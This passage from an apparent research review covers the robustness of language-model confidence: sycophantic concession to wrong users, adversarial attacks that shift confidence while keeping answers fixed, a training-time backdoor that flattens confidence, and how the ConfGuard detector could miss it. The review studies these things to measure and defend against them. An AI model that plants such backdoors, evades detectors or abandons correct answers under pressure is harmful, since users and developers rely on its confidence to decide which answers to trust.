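Full confidence based on perfect agreement was reasonable for the original questions, since the answers were right. But we can't tell from 30 identical answers whether a model's belief is fairly strong or nearly certain. A model with a 97% chance of giving an answer will give it 30 times in a row about 40% of the time. If a challenger who is right 90% of the time disagrees, 97% confidence should fall to 78%, but 99.99% confidence should fall only to 99.9%.

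Xu and colleagues looked for the missing information in related facts. Someone who knows the rest of Viana's career should be harder to mislead about this post. For each target question they wrote several related ones, about eight on average, and calculated

$$S = \hat{p}_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

where p̂<sub>0</sub> is the share of runs that answer the target question correctly, and p̂<sub>i</sub> is the same share for the i-th of m related questions. If a model always gets the target right and gets four related questions right in 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of runs, the product is 0.36 and S is 0.77. Calculating S requires the right answer to every question, so it can help researchers diagnose a model but can't serve as a readout for new questions.

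They then tested two kinds of pressure. In the peer tests, other agents asserted a wrong answer or discussed true facts about it. In the authority tests, the same kinds of material came from sources ranging from friends to academic papers. The table covers only facts with perfect or near-perfect agreement. It compares the 35% of these facts with the lowest S to the 35% with the highest, and shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each group lost.

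| Model | Peers: low S | Peers: high S | Authority: low S | Authority: high S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

Facts with well-known neighbours were consistently more stable. The losses were much smaller than in the first experiment, and these tests used only one piece of misleading material. When all the peers gave the wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 62% on low-S facts and 81% on high-S facts. Both figures were higher when one peer gave the right answer.

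More authoritative sources did more harm than friends, but models are partly right to give them more weight, as was the case with retrieved passages. A model that ignored every paper it disagreed with would do well on this test but would be impossible to correct.

The team also tried to make new knowledge more stable through training. They first taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had not known, and kept a frozen copy of the result as a teacher. They then trained a student copy to give the same answer distribution as the teacher when extra text c, either related or general, appeared before the question x. The training minimises the average of

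$$D = \sum_y P_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{student}}(y \mid c, x)}$$

D is zero when the added text has no effect on the student's probabilities.

| Training | Accuracy without pressure (%) | Average accuracy under pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied wordings of the fact | 92.4 | 30.9 |
| Questions based on supporting text | 85.4 | 33.4 |
| Same distribution in every context | 93.0 | 60.6 |

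Accuracy under pressure was 27 to 30 percentage points higher with Xu and colleagues' method than with the two ordinary methods. They did not report calibration, and their formula rewards a fixed distribution whether the teacher is right or wrong. They acknowledge that the method could also make errors harder to correct later.

### Challenges after the model has answered

Once a model has answered, its reply becomes part of the context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the effect of this reply from the effect of a challenge. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city and recorded the token probability of the choice. Then they asked again, either leaving the first answer visible or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also contained advice attributed to another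 language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser was fictitious, so the team could set its accuracy and choose whether its advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

Most of the detailed results concern Google's Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The team first corrected the model's probabilities by temperature scaling, which gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09, then compared its final confidence in its first choice with the result of Bayes' rule. Positive numbers in the table mean overconfidence.

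| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposes | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With no advice and no visible answer, confidence was almost exactly right. Showing the model its own answer raised confidence by 0.21, although this gave it no new information. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. The ratio is unstable for advice near 50% accuracy, where the ideal change is close to zero, so the gap of 0.30 is the more stable measure.

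When the model saw both its own answer and opposing advice, the two errors mostly cancelled out, leaving its final confidence only 0.09 too high. But after the team adjusted for the effect of the visible answer, the advice still had twice as much influence as it should have. A small average error in an ordinary conversation may therefore come from two large errors in opposite directions.

The confidence levels at which the model switched answers show most clearly that it gave too much weight to advice. Under Bayes' rule, it should switch when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy.

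| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch below | Gemma 3 12B mostly switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice no more accurate than a coin toss led the model to abandon most answers in which it had up to 77% confidence.

Further experiments showed that simple copying doesn't explain why a visible answer raises confidence. On a trivial task about even numbers, the model changed its supposed first answer 74.5% of the time when the team had replaced it with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when it was the model's own correct answer. The source of the answer mattered more, since the bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma then changed its answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

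Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with its own choices. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o behaved similarly. OpenAI's o1-preview also kept its answers when they were visible, but its token probabilities were unavailable, so the team couldn't compare its confidence with the values given by Bayes' rule.

The calculation assumes that the two models make independent errors, but according to the prompt they had learned from the same data. If they tend to make the same mistakes, agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Shared mistakes wouldn't explain the response to advice with 50% accuracy, which was chance level according to the prompt.

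### Several rounds of persuasion

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to persuade six models to accept wrong answers over up to four rounds. The yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and hateful speech, and the messages used repetition, argument, claims of credibility or emotion. After each round, they asked the original question separately and kept this check out of the conversation so it would not influence the next round.

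Stated confidence usually fell before the model changed its answer. It began at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 5 and declined each round until the switch. It stayed high when the model kept its answer, and the model switched sooner when its initial confidence was lower. Arguments could justify some of this decline, but repetition could not.

A developer might use a fall in confidence to predict that an answer is about to change. With Llama 3.2-3B, the weakest model, the developer would have little time to act, because 82.5% of its answer changes came in the first round.

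Asking a model to state its confidence can change how well it resists persuasion. Resistance, the percentage of questions on which persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one, fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by an average of 18.7 points. Llama 3.2-3B generally became more resistant, and Mistral 7B did so on the general-knowledge and medical questions. Mistral 7B's resistance on general knowledge rose by 36.3 points under the basic form of persuasion.

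Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a number may expose hidden uncertainty, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer, but they did not test either explanation. None of the six models was a leading one even when the study appeared, so the direction of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Current models and changed answers

Two studies from October 2026 cover newer models. They count changed answers and don't record a confidence number after the challenge, but their designs show how initial confidence affects the outcome.

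Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They replayed a question, an answer and one line of disagreement, then did the same without that line. They measured the effect of the disagreement as the difference in how often the answer changed. For 240 short moral scenarios, they also sampled 21 first answers from each model to measure sampling agreement.

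Across ten of the models, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's 21 first answers were divided than when they all agreed. This is appropriate, since a model should change its answer more readily when its belief is weak. But even when all 21 agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 17.5 points more often if the user disagreed. Scenarios with unanimous first answers were so common that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers at any level of agreement.

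The rate at which a model changes its answers therefore depends heavily on how many uncertain questions the test contains, and also on the kind of disagreement. GPT-5-mini's rate rose by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed its answer without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. The models' rankings under the two kinds of disagreement were almost unrelated.

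The answer format also affects results, because disagreement often made models more likely to say "no", regardless of which verdict "no" expressed. Huang and colleagues used yes-or-no checks in their persuasion study, so this tendency may explain part of the change they measured.

On arithmetic problems, where the right answer is known, changes of answer that looked similar tended to be helpful in one model and harmful in another. When given the opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, usually after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

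Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured this distinction directly. They selected questions that a model answered the same way four times and had a user push for another answer. The user was wrong when the model was right, and right when the model was wrong. Let H be the share of answers the model gives up when the user is right, and F the share when the user is wrong. With z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

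$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The first number measures discrimination between right and wrong users. The second measures reluctance to concede, with negative values for a model that concedes readily. Two invented models show the difference:

| Model | Concedes to a right user | Concedes to a wrong user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
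| B | 98% | 75% | 1.38 | −1.36 |

Model B abandons far more correct answers, yet both discriminate equally well.

Among the seven real models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and conceded to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. Llama 3.3 70B conceded in at least 96%, whether the user was right or wrong. Sampling agreement was perfect for both right and wrong answers, so it could not have been used to distinguish them. The GPT-6 models could often distinguish them once the user proposed an alternative, perhaps because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one.

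Five of the seven models conceded more readily when the user cited a textbook reference the model couldn't check than when the user simply disagreed. The references also reduced discrimination in four of them, even though they were real when the user was right and fabricated when the user was wrong. More forceful wording clearly increased concessions only in Ministral 14B, and it reduced them in both GPT-6 models.

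In almost every condition, the first challenge was the most likely to succeed. This fits the rule that repetition adds no evidence, but one would also expect it if the easily persuaded cases dropped out first.

Making a model concede less often to wrong users can also make it reject valid corrections. Basta and colleagues told Llama to change an answer only when a re-check or an argument supported the change. Under claims of authority, its concessions to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. For GPT-6 Luna, the same instruction reduced both rates without improving the model's ability to tell valid corrections from wrong ones.

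## Attacks that move confidence and leave the answer unchanged

An answer-preserving attack changes a model's confidence but not its answer, so accuracy stays the same and a developer who monitors only accuracy won't detect the attack.

### Why the same answer can have almost any confidence

If a model always picks the highest-scoring option, its answer depends only on the order of the scores, while its confidence also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose three options have scores of 4, 2 and 1. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives the first option 0.84. Dividing every score by 3 keeps the order, and therefore the answer, the same but lowers that probability to 0.53. Multiplying the original scores by 3 would raise it to 0.997.

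With K options, the top option's probability can be anywhere between 1/K and 1 without changing the answer. The lower limit is one third for three options and one sixth for six. A model that writes free text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, so its lower limit is close to zero. Confidence readouts based on a model's internal states are even less constrained, because no formula ties them to the order of the scores.

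Temperature scaling also divides the scores by a number, but a developer uses the same number for every question. An attacker can choose a different number for each question, and so can lower the model's confidence in a right answer to 53% and raise its confidence in a wrong one to 99%.

The attack leaves the answer unchanged only if the model always picks its top option. A model that samples its answers would give the top option in 53% of runs instead of 84%, so the attack would change many of its answers and lower sampling agreement too.

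### The attacker's problem

Let c(x) be the confidence on input x, and ŷ(x) the model's answer. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ that solves one of two problems, depending on whether the answer is right:

$$\text{right answer: } \min_{x'} c(x') \qquad\qquad \text{wrong answer: } \max_{x'} c(x')$$

$$\text{subject to } \hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x) \ \text{ and } \ d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

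Here d measures how much the input has changed, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. For a picture, d is often the largest change to any colour value. For a text, it could be the number of altered words.

An attack that lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones does more damage than one that lowers confidence everywhere. In the opening example, the attack lowered confidence to 55% on all 100 answers, and software with an 80% threshold accepted none of them. If the attacker instead lowers confidence to 55% on the 88 right answers and raises it to 99% on the 12 wrong ones, the software accepts all 12 wrong answers and none of the right ones. ECE is then 0.51 instead of 0.33, and AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

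This attack requires knowing which answers are right. An attacker who doesn't know can guess, for example by treating high confidence before the attack as a sign that an answer is right.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first developed these attacks against image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack that calculates whether raising each colour value in a picture would raise or lower the classifier's confidence. The attack then shifts every value by the same small step, in the direction that lowers confidence if the classifier is right and raises it if the classifier is wrong. If this changes the predicted class, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If the class still changes, it returns the original picture.

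They tested five classifiers on the 50,000 validation pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the class the target chooses and calculates the changes to each picture using ten other classifiers as stand-ins. The main measure was the error rate among accepted pictures, averaged over all possible acceptance thresholds. For the classifier EfficientNetB0, the strongest black-box attack raised this average from 6.9% to 30.1%, while accuracy stayed at 77.67%. With white-box access and much smaller changes, this average reached 55.3%, and almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong.

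An attack on confidence can use smaller changes than an ordinary attack because it doesn't have to push the picture into another class. It can also succeed partially, since moving one wrong answer above one right answer makes the confidence ranking worse, while an attack meant to change an answer either changes it or fails.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compares four attacks in white-box and black-box versions. The table shows the black-box results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Accuracy was 88.1% throughout.

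| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Lower confidence in every answer | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Raise confidence in every answer | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Lower it in right answers, raise it in wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Move each answer to a random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |

Raising confidence on every input had little effect on ECE because the classifier was right 88% of the time, so even full confidence would be only 12 points too high on average. The same attack would raise ECE more for a less accurate model.

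The most harmful attack has a theoretical limit. If accuracy is q, the wrong answers make up a share 1 − q, and each can contribute an error of 1. The right answers make up a share q, and each can contribute at most 1 − 1/K, because the top option must keep more than 1/K. Adding these gives

$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = (1 - q) + q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

For this classifier the limit is 0.991. The attack reached 0.606 within its limits on queries and on changes to the picture.

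Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. Starting from about 90%, an attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. For a vision transformer, a different type of classifier, the averages were 20 and 884. Part of this difference comes from the probability formula. With two options, confidence p corresponds to a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) between their scores, which is 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Lowering confidence from 90% to 80% therefore requires changing the gap by 0.81, while raising it to 99% requires changing the gap by 2.40.

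These attacks are also harder to detect than attacks that change the answer. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors of altered images. On CIFAR-100, one detected altered images perfectly when a black-box attack changed the class (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.71 when the attack lowered confidence and 0.52 when it raised confidence. Another detector did better on these two versions, at 0.90 and 0.78. White-box attacks that raise confidence remained fairly easy to detect, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.97.

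### Identical answers from vision-language models

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models. These models take a picture and a question and answer in words, whereas a classifier outputs a single label. The attacker has white-box access and alters only the picture, changing each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps, or about 3% of its range. The changes are about as noticeable as those from a slight crop and resize, and a viewer can see them on close inspection in a minority of pictures.

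During the search, the attack kept an altered picture only if every token of the original answer still ranked above the next most likely token by a set margin. The team then had the model write the whole answer again, always taking the top token, and compared it with the original byte by byte. They excluded the 41 of 12,000 items whose answers differed.

The researchers tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three benchmarks. GQA and VQAv2 contain varied questions about pictures, and POPE contains questions about whether an object is present. For each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they chose 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones.

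The attack targeted seven readouts. Token probability and the trained classifiers P(IK) and SAPLMA appeared in the section on paraphrases. CCPS measures how stable the model's output is when its internal states are disturbed, and CCPS-D is a variant suited to gradient calculations. FULL combines the individual readouts, and COUPLED is a classifier that uses only the internal directions involved in choosing the answer.

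The table gives the range of AUROC over the three benchmarks. The first two columns of numbers use the median of the seven readouts. The last column uses only P(IK) and SAPLMA, because the team had separate data to set the attacker's guessing rule for only those two readouts.

| Model | Original pictures | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker guesses from original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
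| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.724–0.797 | 0.000–0.016 | 0.291–0.391 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.780–0.795 | 0.000–0.039 | 0.287–0.367 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.745–0.828 | 0.000–0.020 | 0.304–0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.733–0.774 | 0.008–0.086 | 0.362–0.435 |

When the attacker knew the right answers, AUROC fell below the chance level of 0.5 for 83 of the 84 combinations of readout, model and benchmark, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. The exception was COUPLED for Molmo on POPE, at 0.520, which is not clearly better than chance.

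The values near zero are a worst case. An attacker who knows every right answer can sort the scores accordingly, so the final ranking mostly reflects the attacker's knowledge. The last column is closer to a realistic attack. The attacker lowers high confidence and raises low confidence, which partly reverses the original ranking. A full reversal would turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. This works because the original confidence was informative, so a better readout also gives the attacker better information.

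To measure the practical harm, the team set a threshold on FULL that accepted 10% of wrong answers on the original pictures, and kept it fixed. They then ran an attack that targeted token probability rather than FULL. For InternVL on POPE, 84.8% of the wrong answers went from rejected to accepted. At the model's normal error rate on this benchmark, 89.5% of all its answers are right. The threshold raised accuracy among accepted answers to 96.1% on the original pictures, but under attack this accuracy was only 65.4%, so accepting every answer would have been better. The same was true of 8 of the 12 combinations, and of all 12 when the attack targeted FULL itself. The section on defences without retraining covers the team's test of a separate model as an external check.

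### Two ways to reverse the ranking

Khanmohammadi and colleagues divided the pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares into those with the same text and those with different texts. If w is the share of pairs with the same text, then

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

where the two A terms are the AUROC within each group of pairs.

Suppose a model answers "yes" about two pictures and is right about only one. Both answers are the same, so only the confidence can separate them. Say the right answer starts at 80% confidence and the wrong one at 40%, and an attack can move the right one anywhere between 30% and 90% and the wrong one anywhere between 20% and 70%. These ranges overlap, so the attack can reverse the order, for example by lowering the right answer to 30% and raising the wrong one to 70%. The attack couldn't reverse the order if it could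 lower the right answer only to 75%.

When the texts differ, the ranking can also use them, because some answers are right more often than others. The attack then has to move each score far enough to overcome that difference too.

The results for COUPLED on POPE show why one readout survived. About half the pairs have the same text because the answer is nearly always yes or no.

| | InternVL | Molmo |
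|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with the same text (w) | 0.498 | 0.525 |
| Share of those pairs whose ranges overlap | 0.998 | 0.359 |
| AUROC, same text | 0.002 | 0.567 |
| AUROC, different text | 0.002 | 0.467 |
| AUROC, all pairs | 0.002 | 0.520 |

For Molmo, the attack could not make the ranges overlap for most pairs with the same text, and there were enough of these pairs to keep the total AUROC just above 0.5. Few of Molmo's ranges overlapped on the other two benchmarks either, but only 5% to 7% of pairs there had the same text, and AUROC fell to between 0.25 and 0.29.

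The equation is an identity that holds for any score. It shows where the damage occurs but doesn't explain why Molmo's confidence was harder to change. The overlap also results from the attack, so a developer can't use it to predict which readouts will be robust.

Almost every long answer is unique, so longer answers isolate the pairs with different text. The team prompted three of the models to explain their reasoning, which gave answers with a median length of 77 to 97 tokens. Molmo wrote fairly long answers without this prompt. Only about 3% of the attack's steps kept every token in place. The table shows AUROC before and after the attack.

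| Model | Token probability | P(IK) | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.515 → 0.082 | 0.672 → 0.621 | 0.666 → 0.621 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.540 → 0.184 | 0.676 → 0.430 | 0.615 → 0.432 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.552 → 0.351 | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.618 → 0.580 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.627 → 0.331 | 0.667 → 0.380 | 0.603 → 0.396 |

Even before the attack, token probability was poor at predicting whether long answers were correct, so a system would lose little by dropping it. The trained classifiers were more useful before the attack, and on InternVL and LLaVA they stayed mostly useful under it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether model size, architecture, answer length or sensitivity to small changes in the picture explained this resistance, but none of these distinguished the two resistant models from the other two.

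### Limiting changes to the other probabilities

An attack that keeps the answer fixed can still change the probabilities of all other tokens. One could therefore object that the attack actually makes the model less certain, and that the readouts correctly reflect this. To test this objection, the team limited the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered distributions at every token of the answer. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical.

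With a limit of 0.2, SAPLMA's AUROC was still below 0.5 in all 12 combinations, and the fall was on average 62% as large as without the limit. For Gemma on POPE, AUROC fell from 0.748 to 0.009 without the limit and to 0.061 with it, a fall 93% as large.

A divergence limit of 0.2 still allows large changes. In the example with scores of 4, 2 and 1, dividing by 3 lowers the top probability from 0.84 to 0.53, but the divergence is only 0.23. With a limit of 0.05, only 36% of the fall remained on average, and AUROC stayed below 0.5 in only four combinations, three of them with Gemma. So for the other models, much of the effect depended on changes to the rest of the distribution.

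The best evidence against the objection comes from Gemma. Under the 0.2 limit, its sampled text differed from its normal output no more than two normal samples differ from each other, yet 83% to 93% of the fall remained. At least in this model, the attack can move a readout a long way without noticeably changing what the model would write.

The team also computed the average direction in which the attack moved the models' internal states, then added it to those states while the model processed an unaltered picture. SAPLMA's confidence fell by 0.15 to 0.51, depending on the model. A random direction of the same length had a much smaller effect, between −0.12 and +0.04. This suggests that the readout responds to particular internal directions, even when the picture is unchanged.

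### What this implies for text-only models

A vision-language model produces its answer with a language model, and the readouts in these experiments work the same way without an image. The results therefore support the general point that a written answer doesn't determine the model's confidence in it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also cite earlier findings that text models have internal directions that raise or lower confidence.

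But the experiments don't show that an attacker could achieve the same with text alone. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains about 150,000 colour values, and an attacker can change all of them slightly at once. Text has far fewer parts, and swapping even one token is a comparatively large change that a reader may notice and that may alter the answer. An attacker with white-box access could still use the model's gradients to find promising substitutions, but would have to search among separate options instead of adjusting the input smoothly.

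Kim and Kang found that the token probability of a fixed answer depends heavily on the prompt, which gives some reason to expect that an attack could change a model's confidence without changing its answer. However, they changed most of the prompt, and they supplied the answers without checking that the model would still choose them. A proper test would let an attacker edit a few words, have the model answer again, and count only the cases where the answer stays the same.

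The attack on pictures also needs the model's weights and a separate calculation for every picture. Pictures made for one model had little effect on the others, so the attack mainly threatens systems built on openly available models. The main experiments left out verbal confidence and sampling agreement, the readouts many users of commercial services rely on.

### Planting a trigger during training

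An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The attacker then doesn't need to search for a new alteration for each input. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that made text-only models less certain about multiple-choice questions without changing their answers.

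They first recorded the unmodified model's answer to every question in a training set. They then added a trigger to half of the questions and trained the model further. For a question with a trigger, the training minimises

$$L = \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) - \ln p_y$$

where P is the model's distribution over the options, U is the distribution the attacker wants, and p<sub>y</sub> is the probability of the recorded answer y. The first term is the divergence from the attacker's distribution, and λ sets its weight. The second term rewards the model for keeping its old answer. Questions without a trigger have only the second term, so the model continues to answer them as before.

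The attackers' target U gave every option the same probability. With K options, the loss is then lowest when

$$p_y = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad p_{\text{other}} = \frac{\lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}$$

Each question had six options. If λ is 1, the recorded answer gets 58% and each of the others 8%. If λ is 9, it gets 25% and the others 15% each. The recorded answer stays ahead at any λ, but a larger λ narrows its lead. Real training may not reach this minimum exactly, but the formula shows that lowering confidence is compatible with keeping the answer. A target concentrated on the recorded answer would raise confidence instead, though the team tested only the flat target.

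The attack used 2,000 training questions, 500 from each of four data sets, and the team tested it on a fifth data set. The models were Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. The team used three kinds of trigger: a short inserted string, a slight change of phrasing, and a rewrite of the instructions in Shakespearean style. With the inserted string, the attack succeeded on 97.2% of questions for Yi-34B and 100% for the other three models. Accuracy was similar with and without the trigger.

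The team counted any increase in uncertainty as a success. They measured uncertainty by entropy and by the size of a set of answer options built to include the right one, and reported the lower of the two success rates. A rate of 100% shows that the trigger consistently increased uncertainty, but confidence may not always have fallen far enough to cross a threshold. A trigger that raised and lowered entropy at random would succeed on about half the questions by the entropy measure.

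This makes the weaker results hard to interpret. On four-option questions from a US medical licensing exam, a different subject, Mistral's rate was only 57.2%, while the other three models had high rates. When a prompt asked the models to reason step by step, Mistral's rate was 76.8% and the others stayed at 100%.

Zeng and colleagues tried three ways of removing the backdoor from Mistral:

| Treatment | Success rate of the attack afterwards |
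|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Further training on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
| Deleting suspicious words from the input | 98% |
| Removing the 20% of weights closest to zero | 76.8% |

These results come from one model and one type of trigger. Further training on clean questions probably had little effect because they didn't contain the trigger, so the training never penalised the flat distribution.

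The backdoor and the attack on pictures require different kinds of access. To plant the backdoor, an attacker has to modify the model's weights, for example before publishing it for others to use. After that, anyone who knows the trigger can lower the model's confidence by typing it, without seeing the model's internals or computing anything. The attack on pictures doesn't change the model, but it requires access to the weights for every input.

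### Detectors that look for high confidence

Most backdoor research concerns triggers that make a model produce a particular text. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that backdoored models generate the planted text with unusually high confidence. If an attacker puts the same sentence into 10% of 10,000 training examples and goes through the full set three times, the model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times. It therefore learns to give each word a probability close to 1 when generating the sentence.

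The ConfGuard detector counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. A token at or below that value resets the count to zero, and a run of more than ten raises an alarm. The rule needs only the probability of the top token at each step and added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds.

The team tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three data sets, using five attacks. Averaged over the attacks, ConfGuard detected between 94.1% and 99.8% of the planted outputs. It raised false alarms on 1.4% to 18.6% of normal outputs. The highest false alarm rate was for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of common-sense questions, possibly because the model had seen similar questions in training and was very sure of its normal answers.

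ConfGuard would almost certainly miss the attack by Zeng and colleagues. That attack lowers the top probability, which makes a run of tokens above 0.99 less likely. The answer is also a single letter, so it is too short to produce a run of more than ten tokens at any confidence. The rule would also miss an attack that raised confidence in a one-word answer, because that answer would be too short as well. These conclusions come from the rule rather than from a test, since all five attacks in the ConfGuard experiments made the model write a fixed piece of text and none aimed to lower confidence.

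A detector that instead looked for unusually flat distributions could also flag hard questions, where models are uncertain without any attack. An attacker could also choose a less extreme target, such as 60% for the recorded answer, so that any single reply would look like ordinary uncertainty. The attack would be easier to detect by checking the accuracy of many low-confidence answers. If answers given at 25% confidence are right 80% of the time, something has lowered the confidence without affecting the answers. To notice this, a developer would need the correct answers to a sample of real questions, enough of which contain the trigger.

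## Attacks on the confidence a model states in words

Verbal confidence is generated text, so the stated number need not match the token probability of the model's answer. A change of wording can therefore change the stated number without changing the token probability. An attacker also needs only black-box access to read the stated number.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much a model's stated confidence can diverge from the token probability of its answer. On one set of true-or-false questions, an attack lowered Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence from 43.4% to 22.3%, while the average token probability of its answer went from 92.3% to 92.8%. Before the attacks, the correlation between the two measures across questions was mostly close to zero. The published correlations are too erratic to show whether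 the attacks weakened it further.

### The objective and the searches

The attacks minimise stated confidence. To keep the altered text close to the original, they require the similarity between the two texts' embeddings to stay above 0.8. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, they don't require the answer to stay the same. If the answer changes, the search stops and records the confidence at that point.

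Obadinma and Zhu attacked three parts of the prompt: the question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, here including how to state confidence), and a worked example that shows the model what a reply should look like. Someone other than the person asking could carry out such an attack by altering a question in a database or publishing an altered example that a developer later copies.

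They used four searches, each of which keeps an edit only if it lowers the stated confidence:

- **Synonyms**: delete each word in turn to see how much confidence falls without it, then replace the most influential words first.
- **Synonyms and characters**: use the same ranking, but also add spaces, drop or swap letters, or insert lookalike characters.
- **Random word edits**: replace a word with a synonym, swap it with its neighbour or delete it.
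- **Random typos**: alter about 10% of the characters in each round, for up to 25 rounds.

They also asked for confidence in four ways. The first simply asks for an answer letter and a percentage. The second has the model reason before answering. The third has the model state a confidence for every step of its reasoning and uses the geometric mean as the score. The fourth samples three reasoned replies and averages their confidence.

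### Results for altered questions

The main experiments tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on about 200 questions each from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several facts). Confidence fell by an average of 5.8 points with the synonym search, which lowered it on 29.3% of the questions, and 7.6 points with random word edits, which lowered it on 42.5%. The table gives the average fall in points over the three sets.

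| Way of asking | Llama-3-8B: synonyms | Llama-3-8B: word edits | GPT-3.5: synonyms | GPT-3.5: word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 6.5 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Reasoning first | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Confidence for every step | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| Average of three samples | 8.8 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Asking for confidence at every step produced the least overconfident scores and the largest drops in confidence in both models. The drops were probably largest here because a score built from several numbers can take many values, so it can reflect small changes. With the plain request, the models mostly repeated a few high numbers. GPT-3.5's average confidence was at least 94% on each set and hardly changed.

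Llama's average fall of 9.5 points with the plain request comes mostly from StrategyQA, where its confidence fell 20 points, compared with 4.0 and 4.5 on the other two sets. Its average confidence on StrategyQA was 43% before the attack. A model that picks the likelier of two options should never be less than 50% confident, so the number it stated may not always have been its confidence in the chosen answer.

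Typos worked about as well as synonyms. On Llama-3-8B, random typos lowered confidence by 8.0 points on average, and the search that mixed synonyms with character edits lowered it by 9.8. An attacker selected these typos for their effect, unlike the accidental ones covered earlier.

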